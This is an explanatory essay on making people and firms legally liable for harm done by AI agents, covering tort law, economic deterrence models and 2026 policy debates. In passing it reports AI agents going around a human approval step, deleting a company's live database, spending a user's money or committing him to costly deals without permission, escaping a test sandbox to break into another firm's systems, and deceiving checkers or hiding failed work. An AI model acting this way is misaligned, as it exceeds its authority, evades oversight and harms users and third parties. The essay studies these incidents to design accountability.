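# Making people and firms liable for what their AI agents do

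## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what the law can ask of them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions toward a goal, with little human intervention. A chatbot, by contrast, writes an answer and leaves a person to act on it. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps: it picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, books flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes. The model plans and selects the actions, and software tools, such as the browser or a connection to a database, carry them out. The range of those tools largely determines how much damage a mistake can do.

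One way to get AI agents to behave well is to make the people and firms behind them bear the losses their agents cause, or face some other unwelcome consequence. This gives them a reason to choose, limit and watch their agents carefully.

In law, an agent is a person or organisation with authority to act for another, called the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. But "principal" can still describe the person or firm on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts.

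### Why the agent itself is a poor target

AI systems have no legal personality, meaning they cannot hold rights or owe duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The Law Commission concludes that a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or a company to hold accountable. Legislators could change this by giving AI systems some form of legal personality, which the Commission raised as a "perhaps radical" option. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that, according to the Commission, the law would then need some way to impose a sanction on a system that committed a crime.

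It is hard to say what sanction would deter an AI agent. A fine deters someone who would rather keep the money, prison deters someone who values freedom, and the loss of a licence or a good name matters to someone with a career. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) points out that AI agents do not value any of these things by default. A developer could try to train agents to value them, but Kolt expects that to backfire, because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that prized its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

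Penalties also tend to address the wrong fault. Human agents often do harm out of disloyalty, which incentives can correct, but Kolt argues that AI agents often do harm because they are bad at an unfamiliar task. This explanation is probably too simple for the more capable agents now in use. A group of Singapore lawyers heard of a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. Neither greed nor incompetence explains this behavior well, and the threat of a fine would not obviously have stopped the agent.

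Courts often fine companies, even though companies, like AI agents, are not human. But a company has its own money, and its owners and managers care about losing it.

### The parties behind one agent

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software handles bookings for car rental companies. The deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to the founder in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, and Railway ran the cloud service, whose interface wiped the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Staff at the rental counters could not match arriving customers with their bookings, according to the news site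 TechRound. The founder and Railway later said that the data was back.

Four firms were involved in this one deletion, and some of the people it inconvenienced had probably heard of none of them. The Singapore group, which drew on government, universities, law firms and industry, sorted parties like these into types. The table follows its scheme, set out in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

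| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Design and training of the model, safety tests, built-in guardrails | How others adapt the model and what users ask of it |
| Tool provider | The code of the tool, its security and access rules | When an agent will call the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, security, which models and applications it hosts | What others build on the platform and how they use it |
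| System builder | The agent's standing instructions, its tools, the sequence of steps, points for human approval | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer | The job, the agent's permissions (to read, write or delete), human oversight | Flaws in the system's design, failures of outside tools |
| User | The instruction and its limits, approval when the agent asks for it | Flaws in the system's design, failures of outside tools |
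| Third party | Very little | Every decision above |

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the system builder and PocketOS the deployer. The user was whoever gave the agent its task. Railway comes closest to a tool provider, since the agent did the damage through Railway's interface. The rental companies were customers of PocketOS and could seek a remedy under their contracts. The renters were third parties in the sense that matters most for liability, because the agent harmed them and they had no contract with any of the four firms.

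These are roles, and one firm or person can fill several. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, an early OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI was both developer and system builder. Fowler was the user, and one could also call him the deployer because he had logged the agent into his grocery account. The Singapore group considered the same question about an imaginary customer and treated her only as a user.

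Parties lower in the table know more about the particular job but have less control over the agent's basic behaviour. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that uses an AI system for diagnosis. The provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The company that prepared the training data may have had significant influence over the system, though it never meets a patient. The provider probably owes the patient a legal duty to take care, but if it used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably, the patient may struggle to show that it was negligent. It is less clear whether companies further up the supply chain owe the patient this duty.

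### The basic forms of liability

When parties have a contract, it mostly settles who bears which loss. That contract is little use to the renter at the counter, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Outsiders depend on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

Negligence, the tort that comes up most, is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a shop leaves a floor wet without a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. In common law countries, the customer generally has to prove four things.

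- **Duty.** The shop owed the customer a duty to take care. A duty can exist without a contract: in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic British case, the producer of a bottle of ginger beer was liable for the snail inside it, though the retailer had made the sale.
- **Breach.** The shop took less care than a reasonable shop would have taken.
- **Causation.** But for the missing sign, the customer would not have fallen. A later, unconnected event can break this chain.
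- **Remoteness.** The loss is of a type that the shop could reasonably have foreseen. A broken wrist plainly is.

Foreseeability matters for duty as well as remoteness. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. How exactly the harm happens usually doesn't matter. Someone who leaves a lit barbecue against a wooden fence should foresee a fire, even if nobody could have guessed that a cat would knock the barbecue over.

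But foreseeable harm is not enough to make anyone liable. The Law Commission imagines a household robot whose makers test it rigorously, follow every standard and see no injury in an enormous number of trials. The robot then injures an infant while cleaning a customer's home. Such harm is foreseeable whenever a robot shares a room with a small child. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, so a claim in negligence fails.

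Strict liability closes that gap, because it applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. If a kettle leaves the factory with a fault and burns its owner, the manufacturer pays, however good its inspections were. Whether strict liability covers AI agents depends on the country. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, issued in July 2026. According to the summary, strict liability in the UK covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not an agent that is only software. The European Union's revised product liability rules do cover defective AI systems that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

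Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another commits. When a delivery driver on the job carelessly hits a parked car, the employer pays, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the Taskforce's view, nobody can be vicariously liable under English law for what an AI agent does, because an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using AI.

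Under a related rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, a principal is liable for harm that follows from its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would require roughly the conduct that the whole liability strategy aims to produce.

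Under joint and several liability, if two builders carelessly bring down a neighbour's wall, the neighbour can collect the full cost from either one, and the builder who pays can then pursue the other for a share. The Singapore group considered a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a victim could claim against the developer, the system builder or the deployer and leave them to divide the bill. The firms, rather than the victim, would then have to trace the fault through training, design and instructions, and the group worried about how long that would take.

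### What the strategy asks of them

The group agreed on four considerations for deciding when to impose liability. Accountability means that those who took on an obligation or were at fault bear the loss. Compensation restores victims, as far as money can, to where they were before the harm. Deterrence discourages harmful conduct by attaching a consequence to it. The fourth, room for innovation, weighs against the other three, since overly strict rules may keep useful products off the market.

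These aims conflict in practice. Strict liability is good for victims, but some members of the group feared that it would treat a firm that invested in testing and guardrails just like one that had not. Others replied that a firm that knowingly releases an unpredictable agent should not escape liability merely because it was careful. Which side is right depends largely on how firms respond to the damages they expect to pay.

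Making people and firms liable for what their AI agents do relies mainly on deterrence. The threat of damages has no effect on an agent, but it can strongly influence the deployer, who decides whether the agent gets permission to delete a database.

Liability works after the fact, by making those responsible pay for harm. In 2022 Air Canada's customer service chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Haykel relates that a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The chatbot only answered questions, but the ruling fairly clearly implies that other firms could be held responsible for what their software tells customers.

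A licence sets conditions that must be met before an activity begins. A driver has to pass a test before going on the road and can lose the licence later. Similarly, a public authority could require a firm to meet conditions before it builds or deploys certain agents. The firm could then lose its licence even if no victim ever sues.

A small deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it might owe, so the prospect of owing them does not fully deter it. An insurer can pay in its place, and can also charge careful firms less or refuse to cover reckless ones. But the Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make suitable cover hard to get, and that without cover, victims may go without help or need it at public expense.

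Haykel sets the "stick" of liability beside two other approaches. The "carrot" is immunity from lawsuits for developers who accept measures such as outside audits. The "net" is a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. The net would probably pay victims sooner than liability would, but on its own it would give deployers less reason to be careful.

The strategy looks weakest against two kinds of harm. The first arises from a chain of agents with different principals, as when a traveller's booking agent bargains with a hotel's agent and neither principal sees what the two agents do together. The second is harm that no deployer could have foreseen. The Singapore group thought an agent could cause a loss in a way nobody expected even if every party took reasonable care, and it left open who should pay.

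## How liability on a firm is meant to change what its agents do

Economists have a short model of how the threat of damages changes a firm's conduct. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out. Let x stand for what a firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm an accident does. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. The cost to everybody, firm and victims together, is

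x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. Below x*, another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. Above it, another dollar would prevent less.

A firm that never pays damages can ignore the expected harm, p(x)h. It pays for precautions, x, while somebody else suffers the harm, h, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing on protecting strangers. Strict liability makes the firm pay h as well, so it too has to minimise x + p(x)h. It then arrives at x* by keeping its own costs down, without anyone having to tell it which precautions to buy.

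A negligence rule can produce the same level of care. Suppose courts require firms to spend x* on care and award damages only against those that spend less. A firm that spends less saves on care but becomes liable for the whole expected loss, so its total cost is always more than the x* it would have paid by complying, and it does better to comply.

Under strict liability, courts only have to measure the harm, but under negligence they also have to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took. Courts can't easily see some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. They probably can't easily see how closely an employee reads an AI agent's requests for approval either.

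Even without liability law, customers give firms some reason to make their agents safer, because they pay less for a product they know to be risky. Third parties don't have this influence. In the PocketOS case, for example, the people stuck at the rental counters had no say in which coding agent the booking company used.

### What the principal can change

In the basic model, the same party takes care to avoid an accident and pays damages if one happens. When a firm uses an AI agent, the agent's actions cause or avoid the accident, but the threat of damages deters only the firm.

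So x has to consist of things the principal does, such as picking a more reliable agent, giving it less access, watching it more closely, or using it for fewer tasks. Liability can make an agent's behaviour safer only through choices like these.

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. A firm that expected to pay for the damage would have had a reason to examine all three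 decisions more carefully.

American law can already hold a firm liable for negligently selecting or supervising a human agent, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) extends this rule to AI agents.

Supervision is likely to be the hardest part. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents whose decisions people can't interpret and that operate at great speed and scale. Gabison and Xian add that models sometimes flatter or deceive the people checking them. Limiting access is easier, because a firm can withhold permission to delete a database without understanding why an agent might try to.

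The threat of liability also has to change an agent's set-up before the agent acts, or it can only help the next time. DeBardeleben imagines an agent whose task is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could loosen a numerical tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, and the run would finish with the real problem hidden. A human scientist knows that such a shortcut may cause them trouble later. With an agent, the laboratory has to build in the protection beforehand, for example by having a separate process approve any change.

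### A worked example

Suppose a firm wants an agent to handle payments for a year. Without safeguards, there is a 2% chance that the agent does $1,000,000 of harm to third parties. For $10,000, the firm can buy safeguards, such as a trial period and a human check on large payments, that cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm then falls by $15,000, from $20,000 to $5,000. This is more than the safeguards cost, so they are worth having, and a firm that expects to pay for all the harm will buy them.

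Now suppose the firm has only $400,000 in assets. It can't lose more than that, so buying the safeguards cuts its expected damages from $8,000 to $2,000. That saving of $6,000 is less than the safeguards cost, so the firm doesn't buy them.

A rich firm may also skip precautions if victims often fail to trace the harm to it. If it pays in only half of the cases, precautions reduce its expected damages from $10,000 to $2,500. The $7,500 saving is again too little to justify them.

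Shavell shows that if an injurer pays with probability q, courts should multiply damages by 1/q. Here q is one half, so damages double to $2,000,000 and the rich firm's saving returns to $15,000. Doubling the damages doesn't affect the poorer firm, because it couldn't pay even the original $1,000,000.

| Firm | Expected damages without safeguards | Expected damages with safeguards | Saving | Buys them for $10,000? |
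|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, always pays | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| $400,000 in assets, always pays what it can | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | No |
| The same firm, damages doubled | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Ample assets, pays half the time | $10,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | No |
| The same firm, damages doubled | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that earlier economists used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms. They propose treating them as two separate failures, and the example shows why that is sensible.

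A firm can both escape liability some of the time and be unable to pay the multiplied damages. A firm with exactly $1,000,000 could pay for the harm, but not double that amount. If it escapes liability half the time, doubling the damages still leaves its saving at $7,500, so it goes without the safeguards. The more often firms escape liability, the more money they need to have for the multiplier to work.

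Somebody also has to estimate q, which means guessing how much harm goes undetected. Shavell would reserve the multiplier for injurers who are hard to catch, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, because extra damages for easily detected harm would lead firms to take wasteful precautions. The multiplier therefore seems better suited to an agent that quietly leaks personal data or gives thousands of customers slightly wrong advice than to one that deletes a database, which is easy to notice.

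The safeguards leave $5,000 of expected harm, so the choice between strict liability and negligence matters. Suppose the project is worth $12,000 to the firm. Under strict liability, the firm would pay $15,000 ($10,000 for safeguards and $5,000 in expected damages), so it drops the project. Under negligence, a firm with the safeguards owes no damages, so it pays only $10,000 and goes ahead, even though the project does more harm than good overall.

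Courts ask how carefully someone drove, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Shavell calls this the problem of the activity level. It could matter a good deal for AI agents, since a firm can start a thousand more in an afternoon.

### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that, under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that care then rises with assets. The paper's example is an electric utility with $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

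AI agents probably make it more common for firms to be able to cause more harm than they can pay for. Running a nuclear plant requires a lot of capital, but a start-up with a few laptops can rent a powerful agent by the hour and connect it to other people's bank accounts.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here, because a careful firm pays nothing rather than just paying less often. Under strict liability, a firm with $600,000 won't buy safeguards that cost $10,000, because they save it only $9,000. Under a negligence rule that requires the safeguards, the firm will buy them, because doing so removes $12,000 in expected damages. A firm with $400,000 still won't, because it risks only $8,000 without them.

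People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause won't reliably choose to insure against it. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses the victim would otherwise bear. Many such people will sensibly decline to buy it, which is why some legislators make cover compulsory.

Shavell's later survey lists other remedies, including a tax equal to the expected harm. In the worked example, the tax would be $20,000 without safeguards and $5,000 with them. Even the firm with $400,000 could pay either amount, so it would buy the safeguards to lower its tax. But the government has to know the probabilities of harm in advance, and for a new kind of agent it usually won't. A minimum asset requirement is simpler, but it also keeps out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

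Some firms arrange to have little to lose if they are sued. The economists Che and Spier study this "strategic judgment proofing". Their first example is taxis and livery cars in New York City, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Many victims, often bystanders on the pavement, won in court but couldn't collect damages. This fits the theory that firms take less care when they have little to lose, but the rise in accidents alone can't show that having little to lose caused it.

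### When it helps to make the employer pay

Another remedy is vicarious liability, which reaches past an employee who can't pay to an employer who can.

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) examines when it matters whether a victim can sue the employer or the employee. It may not matter if the two can settle the bill between themselves through wages or a promise to reimburse. Much depends on whether the employee could pay a judgment and whether the employer can observe how carefully the employee works. An employee with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit, and an employer who isn't liable has little reason to insist on care. If the employer is liable, and can train or watch the employee, the work should become safer.

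An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay a penalty. Pommey (2026) shows that when an agent is judgment-proof in this way, the best policy can be to penalize only the principal. This is an exception to the standard result in economics that the split of penalties between principal and agent does not matter.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the deployment. The employer in Sykes's analysis cannot see how carefully someone works, so it rewards employees for avoiding losses and penalizes them for causing them. A principal mostly cannot use such incentives on an AI agent, but it may have means of control that no employer has. It can often run the agent through the same task hundreds of times before trusting it, record every action, and take away a permission in seconds. A deployer who buys a finished agent may have much less control, and liability will then do less to make the agent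 careful.

Liability may still do some good when a firm can't prevent accidents. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the field, explains that a firm that must pay for such accidents will at least do less of the risky activity. The survey also reports Sykes's warning that liability on an employer who can't monitor employees may make things worse, because the employees then expect to pay less for their own carelessness. This danger disappears with AI agents, because the prospect of paying never made them careful.

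### When watching the agent creates evidence against the firm

The most awkward objection to this account is that liability can discourage firms from monitoring their employees. Monitoring prevents some misconduct, but it also produces records of the misconduct it fails to prevent, which make the firm more likely to have to pay. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this objection about crimes by employees, and Kraakman extends it to civil wrongs that are hard to detect from outside.

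Some invented numbers show how this could work with an AI agent. Without detailed logs, the agent has a 2% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm, and victims can trace half of such harm to the firm. With detailed logs, staff spot problems early and the chance of harm falls to 1.5%, but every case can be traced. Logging therefore cuts expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000 but raises the firm's expected damages from $10,000 to $15,000, before the cost of the logging itself. A firm that follows its lawyers' advice may decide to log as little as possible.

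*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) separates measures that uncover misconduct from those that make it harder, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse. Strict liability is a good way to get firms to tighten security, because a better lock doesn't help anyone sue them. By the same reasoning, it should be a good way to get firms to limit an AI agent's permissions, but a bad way to get them to keep logs, investigate misconduct and report it to the authorities, because these can help others sue them.

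One reply is to make the firm liable only if it fails to monitor properly. This removes the penalty for monitoring, but courts must then decide what counts as proper, and a firm that meets the standard no longer pays for the harm its agents still cause.

Another option is to keep the results of monitoring out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. This looks like a poor trade-off for AI agents, because the firm's logs will often be the only evidence a victim has.

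A better reply is to adjust the damages. Suppose an accident does $1,000,000 of harm, and a firm without logs has a one-half chance of having to pay for it. That firm should owe $2,000,000 when it does pay, while a firm with logs should owe $1,000,000. Expected damages are then $20,000 without logs and $15,000 with them, so keeping logs saves the firm $5,000, which is exactly what the victims gain.

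Arlen and Kraakman favour a composite of this sort, in which penalties start high and come down for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does all three still owes the harm divided by the probability of detection. They thought the American sentencing guidelines for companies, which cut fines for firms with compliance programmes, had the right general structure but didn't reward monitoring and reporting enough.

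Monitoring deters employees partly because they fear getting caught, so even the expectation of an audit can improve their behaviour. This part of the argument for monitoring doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no job to lose. Logs of what an agent does are useful only if somebody reads them, either in time to stop an action or afterwards to repair the agent.

### What the human record suggests

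Workers' compensation is a natural place to test how far real firms behave like the firm in the model. Employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, usually through insurance, and many insurers raise the premium of an employer with a bad record, a practice called experience rating. Researchers can compare injuries at employers whose premiums closely follow their own record with injuries at employers whose premiums barely do.

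Even a large effect on workplace injuries would carry over only partly to AI agents. Workplace injuries happen often enough for an insurer to price them, and an injured worker knows whom to claim from. Workers also have their own reasons to avoid injury. None of this holds for a rare, expensive accident involving an agent released last month and a victim who can't tell whose agent it was.

Corporate crime resembles harm by AI agents in that the harm is often hidden and the firm knows far more than the authorities. The evidence there is discouraging. American practice resembles the mix of liability rules that Arlen and Kraakman proposed, in that a company is liable for its employees' crimes but is treated more leniently if it reports them and cooperates. According to Arlen (2022), this structure has enabled the United States to reach more criminal settlements with large companies than any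 other country. But the number of settlements measures enforcement, and a country with many settlements may still have many crimes.

Coffee (2022) thinks the system largely fails to deter. Even record fines seldom move a company's share price. Companies rarely report themselves despite the rewards, and they can easily absorb the penalties as a routine expense. The model predicts this indifference when the fine is smaller than the harm divided by the chance of getting caught, so the evidence doesn't refute it. But it suggests that governments find it hard to set penalties as high as the theory requires.

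The model also treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but shareholders bear most of the damages while a manager decides whether to deploy the agent. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies that found certain corporate crimes were more common where pay or performance reviews depended on short-run profits. They also cite a working paper that found more crime at public companies whose managers owned less of the stock.

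These findings probably apply to AI agents better than any others, because human managers still choose and deploy most of them. A product head whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may accept a 2% risk of liability that the company would face only after they have moved on.

### The White House case for liability over new rules

In autumn 2026 the deterrence argument became central to American AI policy. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he said on CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a bunch of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident (Indonesian outlet JawaPos, *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI*, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push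 leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules.

Bessent was partly arguing against a liability exemption that AI companies had supposedly asked for, but he was conflating two proposals. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm. The request then in the news, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, was for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Such a waiver wouldn't necessarily stop a victim from suing.

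The model supports the general claim. To write safety rules for AI agents, a regulator has to know which safeguards are worth their cost, and firms usually know more about that. Under strict liability, the government only has to measure the harm afterwards. Shavell adds that liability costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because courts get involved only after harm occurs.

These advantages belong mainly to strict liability, but negligence is the dominant rule in existing law. Strict liability is reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. A court applying negligence to an AI agent needs much of the same knowledge that a regulator would need. To make creators liable for whatever they build, Congress would probably have to pass a new law like Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, which would hold developers responsible even if they took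 reasonable care.

Senator Josh Hawley shares Bessent's premise, and predicted at a hearing on 30 September that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. But according to the news site MeriTalk, the plan he described that week would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Recklessness is normally harder to prove than negligence. In the model, a firm that only has to avoid recklessness spends only enough to do so, which may be well below x*.

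Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and still leave no one liable under current law. A firm would expect to pay no damages for the resulting harm, so liability would give it no reason to prevent it.

The administration doesn't seem to rely on lawsuits alone. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a White House group on AI called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. This demand makes sense because, as Arlen objects, a firm that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep quiet about incidents, but it is already a step from pure liability towards regulation.

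Firms that can't pay are a harder problem for the White House position. If an agent could cause $10 billion of harm and its developer is worth $1 billion, the developer will take into account at most a tenth of the loss, even if the law is strict and a lawsuit is certain. Shavell lists direct safety regulation as one remedy but warns that regulators may know too little to write good rules. That warning applies strongly to AI agents and is a reason to keep liability alongside the rules, although the developer would still be unable to pay for the full loss.

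## Treating the agent's act as the act of the firm that uses it

A firm has a reason to prevent harm by its AI agent only if courts will connect the harm to the firm. Lawyers can make that connection by treating the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as the firm's own act. Or they can treat it much like an employee, so that the firm is liable for the agent's mistakes even when the firm itself did nothing wrong. The choice makes no difference in easy cases, but it matters a good deal when a careful firm's agent does something careless.

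### The agent as a tool

When someone sends an email, the message is the sender's act, not the email program's. The tool route extends this idea to software that chooses the words itself. A court first treats the software's output as the act of whoever put it to work, then asks whether that act creates an obligation or breaks a rule.

American contract law took this approach long before anyone sold AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract between their users, even if no person knew of the deal or read its terms. The official comment on the Act explains that a program has no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000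 requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

That condition leaves room for argument when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. On a strict tool theory, he owed the full price, because the agent's agreement counted as his own. The law on human agents, by contrast, binds a principal only if the agent had authority or reasonably appeared to have it, so much would depend on what the other side had reason to believe.

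Torts are harder, because a court usually has to find that somebody was careless. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 dispute over a bereavement fare, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Daly, Allan and Low (2024) discuss this passage in their paper *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

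After rejecting that argument, the tribunal still had to find negligent misrepresentation, which, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. It found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*) and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Carelessness was easy to find because the correct rule was on another page of the airline's website. When an agent makes a bad decision on an unfamiliar task, there will rarely be such clear evidence that its deployer was careless.

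Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it shows the limit of treating an agent as a tool. If the head of a well-kept hammer flies off and hits a passer-by, the carpenter isn't liable, although the manufacturer may be. A deployer that picks a well-tested agent, limits its permissions and monitors it properly is in much the same position as the carpenter.

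Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

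The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It would rule out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but it doesn't make anyone liable. A victim suing in negligence still has to prove a lack of ordinary care, under the general rule described in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill. A firm can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Because this is often the barred argument in different words, courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

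### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, the victim does not have to prove that the firm itself was at fault. The law journal article *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists three requirements: there must be a tort, an employee must have committed it, and it must have happened in the course of employment.

Whether a worker counts as an employee depends on factors such as how much the employer controls the work, who provides the equipment and who stands to profit. The rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors, who run their own businesses, so a firm that hires a plumber isn't normally liable for the plumber's carelessness.

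The employer's responsibility is limited to acts done "in the course of employment". Courts traditionally distinguish a detour, which falls within that limit, from a frolic, which doesn't. A delivery driver who turns off the route to buy a coffee and hits a cyclist is probably on a detour, so the employer is liable. If the driver instead takes the van to another city to see a friend, that is a frolic and the employer isn't liable. Conduct the employer has forbidden can still fall within the job if it is a bad way of doing authorised work.

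The cases Huberman relies on go further. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. This did nothing to serve the Coast Guard, and nobody had specific reason to expect it. The court still held the government liable, because sailors regularly crossed the dock drunk and damage of this sort was a characteristic risk of running a ship. If he had damaged something in the street on his way back to the ship, the government wouldn't have had to pay.

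The Supreme Court of Canada has applied similar reasoning to sexual abuse, considering whether the employee's job significantly increased the risk of that kind of wrong. It held a residential care home liable for an employee who abused children there, because his job gave him a parent's intimacy with them. It declined to hold a recreational club liable for abuse by its programme director, whose work took place in groups and in front of volunteers.

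This is promising for AI agents, whose mistakes are often predictable in general but not in particular. Huberman would apply all three elements to machines. A machine would commit a tort when its outward behaviour fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Deployment would take the place of employment, and the deployer would be liable for torts the machine committed in the course of deployment. The machine would be a "pure legal agent", whose acts have legal consequences for its deployer but none for itself. Huberman has in mind embodied machines such as self-driving cars, but most of the reasoning applies equally well to software.

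The best argument for this proposal is that, under present law, a firm can shed some of its liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent, even if the agent is no more reliable. If a clerk carelessly sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the clerk's employer is liable, however well it trained the clerk. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the customer has to prove that the firm was careless in choosing or supervising it.

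One objection is that a machine can't commit a tort because it doesn't act. Huberman accepts that calling it an actor is a legal fiction, but thinks the fiction is useful. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the best way to beat a chess computer is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, rather than to work through its code. Similarly, since tort law mostly judges outward conduct, a court can ask whether a careful driver would have stopped at the sign, without paying experts to find the fault in a car's software.

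The comparison with employment isn't exact. A victim can sue a careless employee as well as the employer, and the employer can in principle recover the damages it paid from the employee. Nobody can recover anything from an AI agent, so only the deployer is left to pay. Huberman doesn't settle whether "deployer" should mean the user or the distributor.

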